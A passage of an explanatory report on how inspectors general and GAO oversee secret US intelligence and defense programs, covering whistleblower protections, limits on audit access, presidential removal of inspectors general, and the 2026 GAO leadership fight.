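Reprisal is harder if nobody knows who complained. By law, an inspector general may not reveal an employee's identity without consent unless disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation. The ICIG may also give the name to a Justice Department official who is deciding whether to prosecute. DeVine explains that these rules bind only the inspector general. They don't prevent journalists or members of Congress from publishing a name they learn, although other laws protect undercover officers and government records about individuals.

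Keeping a whistleblower's name secret helps least in the smallest programs. If only five people could have seen a failed test, a manager who reads the complaint may quickly work out who wrote it. The Project On Government Oversight has asked Congress to make knowingly exposing an intelligence whistleblower a prohibited personnel practice and to let the victim sue.

### Revocations and referrals in 2025 and 2026

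President Trump has used clearances more openly to punish opponents. In March 2025 he ordered agencies to revoke the access of several people, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had helped represent the 2019 whistleblower. That August, Gabbard announced she was revoking the clearances of 37 current and former officials, whom she accused of politicizing or leaking intelligence. The administration said these actions protected secrets from people who had abused the public's trust.

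Zaid sued, and in December 2025 a federal judge, Amir Ali, temporarily blocked the government from applying the order to him. Ali concluded that *Egan* did not prevent him from hearing the case, because the government had revoked Zaid's access without an individual security judgment. The ruling left agencies free to revoke his clearance through their normal process. It therefore offers little protection to an employee whose agency gives her a hearing and a plausible security reason.

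In April 2026, the DNI's office sent the Justice Department a criminal referral over the 2019 complaint. A criminal referral may frighten an employee more than a demotion. The intelligence reprisal laws don't list referrals or investigations among the actions they forbid, though the law for members of the armed forces expressly bans retaliatory investigations. Since December 2024, the head of an intelligence agency has had to tell the intelligence committees within ten days when someone in the intelligence community refers a misconduct allegation against one of the agency's civilian employees to the Justice Department. The committees can then ask whether that employee had filed a complaint.

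## What inspectors general can see, and who can stop them

The law gives the inspectors general who cover secret programs wide access to records. It also lets an agency head halt their work on national security grounds, and the President can dismiss most of them.

### Which inspector general covers which program

The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 inspectors general whose offices Congress created by law. Seven cover most of the secret programs in intelligence and defense. The ICIG and the CIA's inspector general each have their own statute. The other five work under the Inspector General Act of 1978. They are the Defense Department's inspector general and those of four intelligence agencies inside the department: the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National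 Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. Because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, both the NSA's and the department's inspectors general can examine the same NSA program.

The President nominates five of the seven inspectors general, and the Senate confirms them. The heads of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency appoint their own inspectors general and can remove them.

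An inspector general normally sees only one agency's programs, which is a problem when several agencies share a secret project. Congress has sometimes created special inspectors general who could follow a subject across agencies, as one did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, but none is operating now. The closest current equivalent is the ICIG, who by statute may inspect any intelligence agency after giving its head reasonable notice and coordinating with the agency's inspector general. If the two inspectors general can't agree on who should investigate, and a forum of their colleagues can't settle it, the question goes to the DNI and the head of the department or agency concerned, so the officials responsible for a program can end up choosing who investigates it.

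### Records, witnesses and staff

The ICIG has a right of direct access to all records about the programs the office oversees. Under the statute, a document's classification or compartment is not "in and of itself" a sufficient reason to refuse access, but an agency could still cite secrecy together with some other reason. The CIA's inspector general has the same right to records under the U.S. Code, but that provision lacks the sentence about compartments.

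Both can also question employees and contractors' staff. Anyone who refuses to cooperate can lose a job or a contract, although the agency head imposes the penalty.

The inspectors general of the CIA and the Defense Department can subpoena documents and data from companies and other private parties, and a federal court can enforce those subpoenas. Neither can subpoena a government agency, so if the CIA withholds a file, its inspector general can't ask a judge to order the agency to release it. The Defense Department's inspector general can also subpoena witnesses, such as a contractor's engineer or a retired general, after giving the Attorney General seven days' notice, but can't subpoena current federal employees to testify.

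The Defense Department's inspector general ran into this limit in 2025 while examining Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss air strikes in Yemen. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. The office still reported, in December 2025, that he had broken department policy by sending sensitive operational information from his personal phone. Hegseth said that he had shared nothing classified and that the report cleared him.

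Inspectors general largely choose their own subjects, though Congress assigns some by law and asks for others. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG) may conduct any investigation he or she judges "necessary or desirable." An audit usually covers a whole program and must meet the strictest standards of evidence, an inspection covers one part or site, and an investigation concerns a person's conduct. For a secret program, the harder problem is knowing what to ask for. The ICIG's statute doesn't require the Director of National Intelligence to give the office a list of compartments, so an auditor could have a right to records without knowing they exist.

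The ICIG and the CIA's inspector general hire their own staff, but neither has the final say on whether those people get clearances. Their budgets also depend on the agency, but Congress sees the amount the inspector general first requested and any comment that a lower figure would "substantially inhibit" the work. Each must also have a lawyer who answers to an inspector general and not to the agency. That independence matters because the DNI's own lawyers had much to do with the delays in 2019 and 2025.

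### Reporting to the agency head and to Congress

Inspectors general send most of their findings, including their twice-yearly reports, to the agency head, who passes them to Congress. When they learn of a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, they must report it immediately to the agency head, who has seven days to forward the report to Congress and may add comments. Officials call this report a seven-day letter, according to the Congressional Research Service. Unlike the urgent concern procedure, the seven-day letter doesn't depend on an employee who wants to go to Congress.

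The ICIG and the CIA's inspector general must also report some matters to the intelligence committees directly and at once. Atkinson used one of these provisions in 2019, when he and the acting DNI could not resolve their dispute. The others apply when:

- an inquiry focuses on a senior official, such as one the President appoints
- the inspector general refers possible criminal conduct by such an official to the Justice Department, or hears whether it will prosecute
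- the inspector general has tried every alternative and still can't get significant documents

The first of these might have changed how the 2025 complaint about Gabbard was handled. The ICIG's statute covers any "investigation, inspection, audit, or review" that focuses on an official in her position, but leaves unclear whether checking a complaint's credibility counts as a review. If it does, Tamara Johnson, then the acting ICIG, should have told the committees about her review without waiting for Gabbard. The Defense Department inspector general's section of the U.S. Code has no similar list.

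### Getting into special access programs

The Defense Department's inspector general is responsible for auditing the whole department, including its special access programs, but the staff who do the work still have to be "read in," or formally granted access. A 2010 Pentagon directive required the inspector general to maintain a dedicated group trained to audit, inspect and investigate these programs. Such a group saves time because nobody has to start the clearance process from the beginning when a problem appears. It also means that only a small part of the office can work on these programs, and an expert in software testing, for example, may not be in the group.

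The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* lets the Secretary of Defense prohibit the inspector general from "accessing information" in several sensitive categories or from carrying out an audit. A decision by the Secretary can therefore override the inspector general's authority, though the special access rules alone don't.

The public learns little about what these audits find. Inspectors general under the 1978 act must post their audit reports online within three days of giving the agency the final version, but they can't post classified material. If no report appears, the office may have found nothing, never looked, or sent its findings only to people with access.

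### When an agency head can stop an inquiry

In most of the government, an agency head has no power to stop an inspector general. The *IG Act*, as reprinted by the housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG), forbids an agency head to "prevent or prohibit" any audit, investigation or subpoena. Congress made exceptions for intelligence and defense, where an auditor's questions could expose an agent or an ongoing operation.

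| Who can stop the work | What the official can stop | Required finding | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNI | Any inquiry by the ICIG | Necessary to protect "vital national security interests" | DNI's reasons within 7 days |
| CIA director | Any inquiry or subpoena by the CIA's inspector general | Same as for the DNI | Director's reasons within 7 days |
| Secretary of Defense | An audit, investigation or subpoena by the department's inspector general, or access to information, in five sensitive areas | Necessary to preserve "national security interests" | Inspector general's statement within 30 days, then the Secretary's reasons within another 30 |

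The 1978 act also lets the Secretary of Defense, in consultation with the DNI, stop an audit or investigation by the inspectors general of the NSA and the department's other three intelligence agencies. The Secretary must then give Congress the reasons within seven days.

The main provision lets the Secretary stop audits involving sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations related to national security, or any other matter whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The last category is broad enough to cover almost any special access program. The Secretary also has general "authority, direction, and control" over audits in these areas and could narrow one without stopping it. Using that authority requires the same notice to Congress.

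If the CIA director stops an audit by the agency's inspector general, the director must give the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days. If the Secretary of Defense stops one, the Pentagon's inspector general has 30 days to tell Congress, and the Secretary then has another 30 days to explain. The Pentagon's procedure is slower, but it has one advantage for Congress, because the inspector general sends the first notice and the Secretary can't hold it back. At the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the official who stopped the inquiry also reports it. The inspector general there may comment on the official's reasons but might not be allowed to see all of them.

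The notices also go to different lawmakers. The DNI and the CIA director report to the intelligence committees. Under the Pentagon's statute, notices go to the Armed Services committees and the committees that oversee government operations. Congress amended that list in 2022 but kept the Armed Services committees on it. None of the statutes requires the agency to let the inquiry resume after Congress is notified, so lawmakers who object would have to use the budget, a subpoena or new legislation.

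Few uses of such powers are publicly known. In January 1998 Attorney General Janet Reno used a similar power at the Justice Department to delay the release of an inspector general's report on the CIA, Nicaraguan rebels and cocaine trafficking. The department published it that July. The statements the DNI and CIA director send to Congress can be classified, so the public might never learn that either had stopped an inquiry.

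Officials who want to hide a problem have good reason not to use these powers, because Congress would receive a notice and know where to look. Hegseth could arguably have tried to stop the Signal inquiry on the ground that it involved operational plans, but he let it proceed. Slow replies and delayed access would attract less attention, because they don't require a notice from the agency head and an inspector general must report missing documents to the intelligence committees only after trying every other way to get them.

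### Removing the inspector general

An inspector general who has one inquiry stopped remains in office and can object to Congress. If the inspector general is removed, a successor takes over every open inquiry and can drop any of them.

The President may remove the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG), the CIA's inspector general and the Defense Department's for any reason, but must first explain the removal to Congress. Since December 2022, the law has required a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days in advance. For the ICIG and the CIA's inspector general, only the intelligence committees receive this rationale. The April 2026 printing of the U.S. Code still contains this rule for the ICIG.

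The 2022 law also limits two ways around the notice period. The President can no longer announce a dismissal and put the inspector general on leave for the 30 days, as Trump did with Atkinson in 2020, unless the inspector general's presence in the workplace poses one of several listed threats. The President also has less freedom to install an outsider as acting inspector general. The designated deputy now takes over automatically, and anyone the President picks instead must normally have worked in an inspector general's office for at least 90 days of the previous year. The President must give Congress 30 days' notice of that choice too.

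For the permanent job, these rules require only that the President nominate someone with relevant ability, without regard to party. Christopher Fox came to the ICIG's office from Gabbard's staff. Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs before Trump made her that department's inspector general, according to *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms 2026). Having worked for the people they now oversee may help inspectors general understand an agency, but it also gives employees reason to doubt that complaints about those people will get a fair hearing.

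### The dismissals since January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days after Trump returned to office, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. It gave Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the detailed reasons. Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, was among them, as Shane (2025), in *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*, reported. By June 2026 Trump had fired nearly 20, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*

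Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025, eight months after the firings, Ana Reyes, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that Trump had broken the notice law. She declined to reinstate the inspectors general, reasoning that he could send Congress the notice and remove them again 30 days later. The ruling leaves the law with little force against a President who ignores it. Congress had already lost the month in which it could have asked what each inspector general was investigating.

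Storch's deputy, Steven Stebbins, was the Pentagon's acting inspector general for most of 2025, including during the Signal inquiry. His report on Hegseth is good evidence that an acting official can still investigate a cabinet secretary. But a magazine had already published the messages, and the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the inquiry. An acting inspector general who found a problem in a waived program would have no such public support.

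### The case for presidential control

The administration bases its constitutional argument on the President's executive power under Article II. Inspectors general work in the executive branch, can issue subpoenas and can refer people for prosecution. On this view, the President is responsible for how officials use those powers, so he must be able to dismiss any he doesn't trust without waiting for Congress or needing it to approve his reasons. Voters can't remove an inspector general who misuses the office, though they can hold the President to account.

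Critics argue that an inspector general whom the President can remove without explanation will hesitate to investigate the President's appointees. The Senate committee that considered the Inspector General Act of 1978 wanted to end the "inherent conflict of interest" that arises when managers control the audits of their own programs. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues in its March 2026 report *Undoing Accountability* that Trump's choices for inspector general posts have compromised the independence of those posts.

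The courts are still deciding how far the President's power to remove officials extends. In October 2026 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, rejected the administration's claim that civil service law usurps presidential power. He wrote that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner, 2026). In November, after the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling on the removal of agency heads, an appeals court considered Trump's bid to remove members of two small boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

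Those disputes are mainly about whether Congress can protect officials from dismissal. The 2022 law requires much less, since the President can still remove an inspector general for any reason after explaining it and waiting a month. A President could therefore win those disputes and still have to give notice. The law also already allows immediate leave when an inspector general's presence poses certain threats, which weakens the administration's best reply, that even a month matters if an inspector general is leaking secrets or abusing an investigation.

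### Pressure that stops short of dismissal

In a speech to senior officers on September 30, 2025, Hegseth said the inspector general process had been weaponized in favor of complainers and poor performers. He promised faster handling of complaints and an end to frivolous and anonymous ones. He had a point about delay, since officers can miss promotions during a long inquiry, and GAO's 2020 review found that some intelligence inspectors general took more than a year, on average, to close a case.

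Ending anonymous complaints would do more harm in a secret program than elsewhere. Someone on a very small team may not want to give their name, even to an inspector general. An anonymous complaint is harder to check because investigators may be unable to ask follow-up questions, but it can still show them which test results to request.

The next day, the White House budget office, headed by Russell Vought, withheld money from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which coordinates inspectors general and investigates complaints against them. The office said inspectors general had become partisan and corrupt. It later released part of the money. Lawmakers from both parties warned that Hegseth's and Vought's actions would discourage whistleblowers and weaken inspector general offices, according to Newhouse (2025, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general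 independence*).

Inspectors general now have fewer staff and publish less. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had shrunk by 19 percent since the end of 2024, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors General*. Katz and Alms found that these offices issued 15 percent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than they averaged in the same months of 2020 to 2024. The autumn 2025 government shutdown fell in that period and probably explains some of the drop. The figures also leave out the CIA and the DNI's office, and a count of reports can't show whether the ones not issued would have mattered. One acting inspector general called this "the best time" to do the job because of the administration's focus on fraud.

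### Who investigates the inspectors general

Complaints against inspectors general and their senior staff go to the council's Integrity Committee, made up mostly of other inspectors general. The Justice Department first checks each complaint for possible crimes, and the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal employees from unlawful personnel practices, checks whether it falls under its own authority. If the committee decides to investigate, it asks an uninvolved inspector general's office to do so. The committee then sends the findings to whoever appointed the accused official, who decides how to respond.

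GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), released in June, found serious weaknesses in this system. Between October 2020 and March 2025, the committee received 16,245 complaints, of which 460 became cases for review, and completed 15 investigations. A single program manager decided which complaints were frivolous, although the committee's standards required a lawyer to check those decisions. GAO estimated that only 24 percent of cases met every deadline for opening and review.

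The law limits the investigations to 150 days, but the five that GAO examined took between 427 and 1,246 days. The investigating offices did not send 37 of 90 required monthly updates. In its final reports, the committee sometimes reached different conclusions from the investigators without fully explaining why. GAO chose the five investigations by judgment, so they may not be typical of all 15. The council accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

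These failures could leave an employee wronged by an inspector general waiting three years for an answer, and an innocent inspector general under suspicion for just as long. The Daily Signal's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* cites an allegation that the committee singled out Joseph Cuffari, the Trump-appointed inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, after he criticized the Biden administration's border policies. GAO's main findings, which concern missed deadlines, weak supervision and poor documentation, neither confirm nor disprove that allegation.

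House Republicans used GAO's report to press for change. In July 2026 the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report* (2026) announced a letter to the council's chair, by then Cheryl Mason. A Republican bill, H.R. 9725, would abolish the council and transfer some of its functions. A group of government accountability nonprofits strongly opposed the bill in CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026). GAO had recommended fixing the Integrity Committee's procedures, and its findings don't show that another body would do the job better. Abolishing the council would also remove the organization through which some 70 inspectors general defended Atkinson's handling of the 2019 complaint.

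## Why Congress's own auditor has limited access

Unlike an inspector general, GAO works for Congress, so no agency head can order it to drop an audit. But an agency can refuse to hand over its records, and when the records concern intelligence, GAO usually can't sue to get them.

### How an audit starts

The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can start an audit without a request. Either chamber of Congress can also order one, any committee can request one on a subject within its jurisdiction, and some laws require them. In practice, lawmakers set most of the agenda. Hinton (2001), in *Observations on GAO Access to Information on CIA Programs and Activities*, told two House subcommittees that almost 90 percent of GAO's staff time went to work for congressional requesters, generally committee chairs and ranking members.

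Section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code requires every federal agency, including the CIA, to give GAO the information it needs about the agency's duties, activities, organization and finances. GAO must keep that information as confidential as the agency head must.

If an agency refuses to provide a record, the Comptroller General can send its head a written request, which must be answered within 20 days. If the agency still withholds the record, the Comptroller General can file a formal report on the refusal and then sue in federal court. But the Comptroller General can't sue for a record about activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for one that a statute specifically exempts from disclosure. The President or the White House budget director can block other suits by certifying that the record contains internal deliberations or law enforcement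 information and that disclosing it could substantially impair the government's operations.

These exceptions limit only GAO's power to sue. The agency holding the record still has a legal duty to provide it, but no court will order the agency to do so.

GAO first used its power to sue in 2002, when it took Vice President Dick Cheney to court for records of his energy task force, as the Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* (2002) explains. A district court ruled that the Comptroller General lacked standing. A 2017 law confirmed the right to sue but left the exceptions for intelligence in place.

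GAO may not audit confidential, extraordinary or emergency spending that the CIA director accounts for by signing a certificate, or other sensitive intelligence transactions that the President exempts. The intelligence committees may review both kinds. Hinton told the subcommittees that the certified account covered only part of the CIA's money. He also rejected the idea that the director's duty to protect intelligence sources and methods barred GAO's access, because giving GAO such information would be an authorized disclosure.

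### The CIA's long refusal

After 1947, GAO audited the CIA's ordinary, receipted spending. In the late 1950s, it proposed to also examine whether CIA programs were efficient and effective. The CIA's director agreed but restricted what the auditors could see. In May 1961, the Comptroller General concluded that these restrictions made a proper review impossible. The chair of the House Armed Services Committee accepted this conclusion in July 1962, and GAO stopped auditing the CIA completely.

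Nearly 40 years later, GAO had still not gone back. The CIA readily helped it with some subjects and refused to help with others. When auditors reviewing the State Department's anthrax vaccinations asked for the CIA's view of the threat, they got a meeting within two weeks. But the CIA wouldn't meet auditors who were examining how it produced its estimates of foreign missile threats, and officials at three other departments said the CIA had asked them not to cooperate either. In a review of how agencies disciplined their staff, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave auditors access to their personnel files, while the CIA only let them read its regulations and take notes.

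The CIA refused GAO requests when it thought they implied oversight of its own work. Hinton said that the refusals had nothing to do with how highly classified the material was, and many GAO staff had the necessary clearances.

Congress is partly responsible for GAO's limited access. Its intelligence committees had generally not asked GAO to review the CIA, and Hinton said GAO had made a "conscious decision" not to press for access that few lawmakers were requesting.

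### Two readings of the law

The legal quarrel dates mainly from 1988, when GAO asked how information about crimes by Manuel Noriega, then Panama's ruler, had affected American policy. The National Security Council asked the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) whether it had to cooperate. The Justice Department's *Investigative Authority of the General Accounting Office* (1988), the OLC's answer, gave two reasons why it did not. (GAO went by that older name until 2004.)

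The OLC's narrower reason concerned the law that lets GAO evaluate programs the government carries out "under existing law". The OLC took this phrase to mean programs based on a statute, and said that foreign policy rests instead on the President's own constitutional powers. Its broader reason was that a 1980 law on intelligence oversight had made the intelligence committees "the exclusive means" for Congress to obtain confidential intelligence.

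GAO rejected both arguments the next year. Lawmakers had asked it to check whether agencies had properly answered congressional requests for documents about the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and officials diverted some of the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. The Justice Department refused on behalf of the whole executive branch. GAO (1989) replied that it could evaluate almost any activity carried out under existing law. It added that reviewing how agencies answered requests from Congress didn't require secret intelligence, but it still had to abandon the work.

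The OLC had a reasonable case about Noriega, because GAO had asked about foreign policy decisions without tying its questions to any statutory program. But the argument shields few intelligence programs from GAO review, because Congress created the CIA and funds its work by statute. GAO's own reading is too broad, since nearly everything the government does is "under existing law" in some sense.

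The OLC's second argument is weaker than its first but matters more for secret programs. The 1980 law required agencies to keep the two intelligence committees informed but didn't forbid them to inform anyone else. The OLC relied on lawmakers' statements about the bill, which are good evidence that they wanted fewer people to receive secrets. The Senate's report said the law would cut the number of committees receiving certain reports from seven to two. But requiring agencies to volunteer reports to two committees doesn't bar them from answering Congress's auditor, and none of the statements the OLC quoted mentions GAO. President Jimmy Carter called the new system "comprehensive" when he signed the law, but that doesn't imply it was exclusive.

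Another 1980 law counts against the OLC's view. That April, six months before the oversight law, Congress barred GAO from suing for foreign intelligence records. The bar would have had little purpose if GAO had no right to them. The OLC answered that the later law ended any right GAO had, but courts are reluctant to find that Congress repealed a right without saying so. Congress has since required that reports on the most secret intelligence programs also go to the Appropriations committees, so it evidently doesn't regard the intelligence committees as the only route.

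GAO therefore has the better reading of the law, but this has helped it little because agencies follow the OLC and the bar on lawsuits makes it hard to get a court ruling.

### How far the 1988 opinion spread

Agencies later used the opinion against audits that had little to do with spying. In 2006 the DNI's office declined to comment on GAO's recommendations about sharing sensitive but unclassified information. The office wrote in a letter that GAO had no authority to review its intelligence activities, according to POGO's *The Director of National Intelligence is "beyond the GAO's purview"*.

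In 2009 a group of lawmakers, including the chairs of both Judiciary committees, wanted to know how many jobs were unfilled in the FBI's Counterterrorism Division. The FBI gave GAO overall vacancy figures for its headquarters but not for specific national security divisions. It argued that counterterrorism jobs were part of the intelligence budget and so outside GAO's authority. In a letter to two senators, Gene Dodaro, then the acting Comptroller General, wrote that the Department of Homeland Security had cited the opinion when it withheld standard operating procedures from a review that wasn't about intelligence (GAO 2010). He stressed that outright refusals were rare across the government.

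### The 2010 compromise

In 1987, Senator John Glenn and Representative Leon Panetta, who later became the CIA's director, each introduced a bill to clarify GAO's authority to audit the CIA. Neither bill became law.

The next serious attempt came with the intelligence bill for fiscal 2010. The Senate's version confirmed that GAO could audit intelligence agencies, but let only the intelligence committees request audits involving covert action or sources and methods. The House's version required the DNI to give GAO the information it needed for an audit requested by a committee with jurisdiction, unless withholding it was necessary to protect "vital national security interests".

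In March 2010 the Obama administration threatened to veto the bill if it included either provision. In a letter quoted by the Center for Effective Government, budget director Peter Orszag wrote that the change would "undermine the president's authority and responsibility to protect sensitive national security information". He also thought it would damage the relationship between the DNI and the intelligence committees. That concern has some merit, because agencies may tell a small committee more if they don't expect auditors working for other committees to follow up. But the House version gave the DNI a way to protect the most important secrets, and the Senate version left audits of the most sensitive subjects to the intelligence committees.

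The House tried again in May, voting 218 to 210 to add a narrower provision to a defense bill, Secrecy News (2010) reported. The provision covered only audits requested by the intelligence committees. Representative Mac Thornberry objected that it put the whole bill at risk of a veto.

Under the compromise that became law in October 2010, the Director of National Intelligence would write a directive on the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) access after consulting the Comptroller General. The US Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States* (2021) requires the directive to be consistent with both GAO's statutes and the National Security Act, but does not specify which prevails if they conflict. GAO staff who leak intelligence face the same penalties as staff at the agency that provided it.

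Before the vote, Robert Litt, the DNI's general counsel, set out the administration's reading in a letter. He wrote that the provision did not change the underlying law and that the directive would conform to "relevant opinions" of the OLC. Feinstein (2010), in *Intelligence Authorization Act*, put his letter in the Senate's record and told her colleagues that it would be "the DNI's directive". The compromise thus let the executive branch write the rules for access to its own records, relying on a legal opinion that GAO disputed.

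### What Directive 114 allows

The first draft of ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 114, would have let agencies withhold information about intelligence budgets and much about personnel. A congressional official complained to Secrecy News that GAO "cannot look at anything that involves money or people". The final version took effect in June 2011 and is less restrictive.

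| What GAO asks for | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| Relevant finished intelligence that has already circulated, information on running a government-wide program, or public information | Generally provide it |
| Other information, for an audit that isn't about core intelligence work | Decide case by case |
| Information within the intelligence committees' purview, for an audit of collection, analysis, counterintelligence or intelligence funding | Generally withhold it |
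| Sources and methods, or covert action | Withhold it |

The directive also bars agencies from categorically refusing GAO, or from withholding information only because the intelligence budget pays for the program. The FBI had made that budget argument, but GAO published a report on the FBI's counterterrorism vacancies in April 2012, so the new rule probably helped.

The head of each intelligence agency decides what GAO may see of that agency's information. If a junior official refuses a request, the agency must have a way to take the dispute to someone more senior, and it must look for alternatives, such as a briefing in place of a document. A final refusal must be in writing, with reasons, and the DNI's office gets a copy. But nobody outside the agency can overrule the refusal, and the directive doesn't require the agency to tell Congress about it, so GAO has to do that itself.

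Dodaro welcomed the presumption of cooperation but worried about the rule on "core" intelligence work. He warned the DNI in April 2011 that agencies had previously taken "a very expansive view of what 'intelligence' entails," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO*.

Under a CIA regulation issued that October, even if an intelligence committee asks GAO to examine the CIA's core work, the CIA withholds the restricted material from GAO and sends it directly to the committee. McClanahan (2022) described this arrangement in *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* and concluded that GAO could investigate "basically nothing" in the intelligence community.

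The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has done some work on intelligence agencies. Comptroller General Gene Dodaro testified in 2018 that GAO had recently examined their facilities and contract management, and in 2020 GAO published a review of how six intelligence inspectors general handled whistleblowers. But all of this work concerned administration. If a congressional committee wanted to know whether a secret surveillance system worked as the CIA claimed, the CIA could send the committee the test results without letting GAO's engineers see them, and the committee might have nobody qualified to judge them.

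### Special access programs

GAO has had more access at the Pentagon than at the CIA, including to some of the Pentagon's most secret programs. A CIA official wrote in a 1994 memorandum that defense intelligence agencies didn't take the CIA's "hard line" with GAO and generally tried to cooperate. FAS's *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs* quotes the memorandum and adds that GAO has published many unclassified reports on special access programs.

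One of these, GAO's *DOD Is Strengthening Compliance With Oversight Requirements*, was about oversight itself. The auditors found that the Air Force and Navy had not fully followed the Pentagon's rules for reporting on their programs, and that some of the department's reviewers had trouble getting access in time. The two services had also exempted a growing number of contracts from checks by the office that normally inspected contractors' security. The report showed Congress where the Pentagon's own supervision was weak, though it named no dangerous program.

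The Pentagon added GAO access to its policy on special access programs in 2010, while the White House was still threatening to veto legislation giving GAO a similar right of access to intelligence. Under the Pentagon policy, auditors would get access if they had the right clearance and the director of the department's special access office agreed, after consulting the leaders of a defense or intelligence committee.

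The 2024 rules are slightly more restrictive than the 2010 policy. Under the new rules officials "may" admit GAO staff, where the 2010 wording was "shall". Auditors read in for one project can't use that access to examine other programs. Any committee with jurisdiction can still request an audit, but if the House Oversight Committee requested one, the department would normally consult the defense committees' leaders before giving the auditors access. The rules don't specify what happens if one of those leaders objects.

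Waived programs are even harder for GAO to audit, since it is not on the Department of Defense's short list of those who may see them. The rules on GAO's access don't mention waived programs, so an auditor would presumably need approval from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. The request would also almost certainly have to come from one of the few lawmakers who know about the program. An audit ordered by law would avoid the consultation, but Congress would have to legislate about a program that most of its members don't know exists.

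The Pentagon also refuses GAO for reasons other than secrecy. In December 2008 it denied GAO certain operational plans that auditors needed to determine whether commanders had planned for using contractors in future wars. GAO published its report in March 2010, six months late, and noted that it had not seen the plans. The current version of the DoD's *Government Accountability Office (GAO) and Comptroller General Requests for Access to Records* (2009) requires the department to decide on such a request within 21 days and on an appeal within another 14. It also directs officials not to deny GAO intelligence information categorically, even though GAO can't sue for it.

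### Proposals for a stronger right

Dodaro told House appropriators in 2018 that it would help if Congress made GAO's authority clear to the intelligence agencies. He said in 2019 that GAO had more difficulty when a request came from a committee other than the intelligence committees, and that GAO could do more to check whether the agencies' investments paid off. A year later he reported no change.

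McClanahan, who runs a public interest law firm, asked House appropriators in 2022 to revive the House's 2010 provision. He repeated the request to Senate appropriators in *Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* (McClanahan, 2023). His best argument is that more people at GAO hold the clearance needed for compartmented intelligence than work for the two intelligence committees combined. A committee aide argued in 2019 that no reform was necessary because agencies cooperated whenever an intelligence committee was behind the request, but the CIA's regulation contradicts that claim.

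A stronger right of access would still raise the executive branch's concern about leaks, because each audit adds people who know a secret, even if they are cleared. But the Pentagon has admitted GAO staff to special access programs for decades, which suggests that the risk is manageable. Even with a clear right of access, GAO would need a committee willing to use it.

### GAO in 2026

Dodaro's 15-year term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, GAO's chief operating officer, became acting Comptroller General. She inherited a conflict with the White House. GAO has repeatedly found that the Trump administration unlawfully withheld money Congress had appropriated, most recently in a September 2026 decision involving $810 million. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, responded that GAO had become "hyper partisan", and the administration argues that GAO, as an arm of Congress,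 has no authority over the executive branch. In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, but Congress kept it roughly level. In November 2026, Government Executive reported that Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins had rebuffed a GAO review of plans to relocate her department's staff.

On November 16 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy, to head GAO for the next 15-year term. Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, calls the nomination of a top budget office official for the job unprecedented. By law, a commission of ten lawmakers recommends candidates to the President. The last search took more than a year, but this time members had 24 hours to suggest names, a process that leading Democrats called a "sham", according to Heckman (2026), in *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*.

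Ueland told senators "I'm not here as a plant" and promised to oversee the administration he had served (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). He has also been staff director for Republicans on the Senate Budget Committee. Senator John Curtis, a Republican who had feared that the nomination was too partisan, accepted his assurances. Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, said it would be "lunacy" to give him the post.

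The choice matters for audits of secret programs because they depend heavily on the Comptroller General's persistence. He or she signs the formal demands for records and decides whether to sue and how hard to press when an agency calls something core intelligence. The budget director, currently Ueland's boss, is one of the two people who can certify that a dispute over a record should not go to court.

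A Senate committee advanced Ueland's nomination on December 1. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, has kept Ueland out of the group of nominees the Senate plans to confirm together, so Ueland needs a separate vote. Democrats expect to control the Senate from January, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised a bipartisan search if the seat is still empty then.

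## How problems in past secret programs came to light

GAO exposed none of the five cases compared here. Inspectors general investigated three while they were still secret, and two of those investigations found serious faults. Even so, the public learned about most of these problems from newspapers, sometimes years after an official had put the same facts in a classified report.

### Surveillance without warrants

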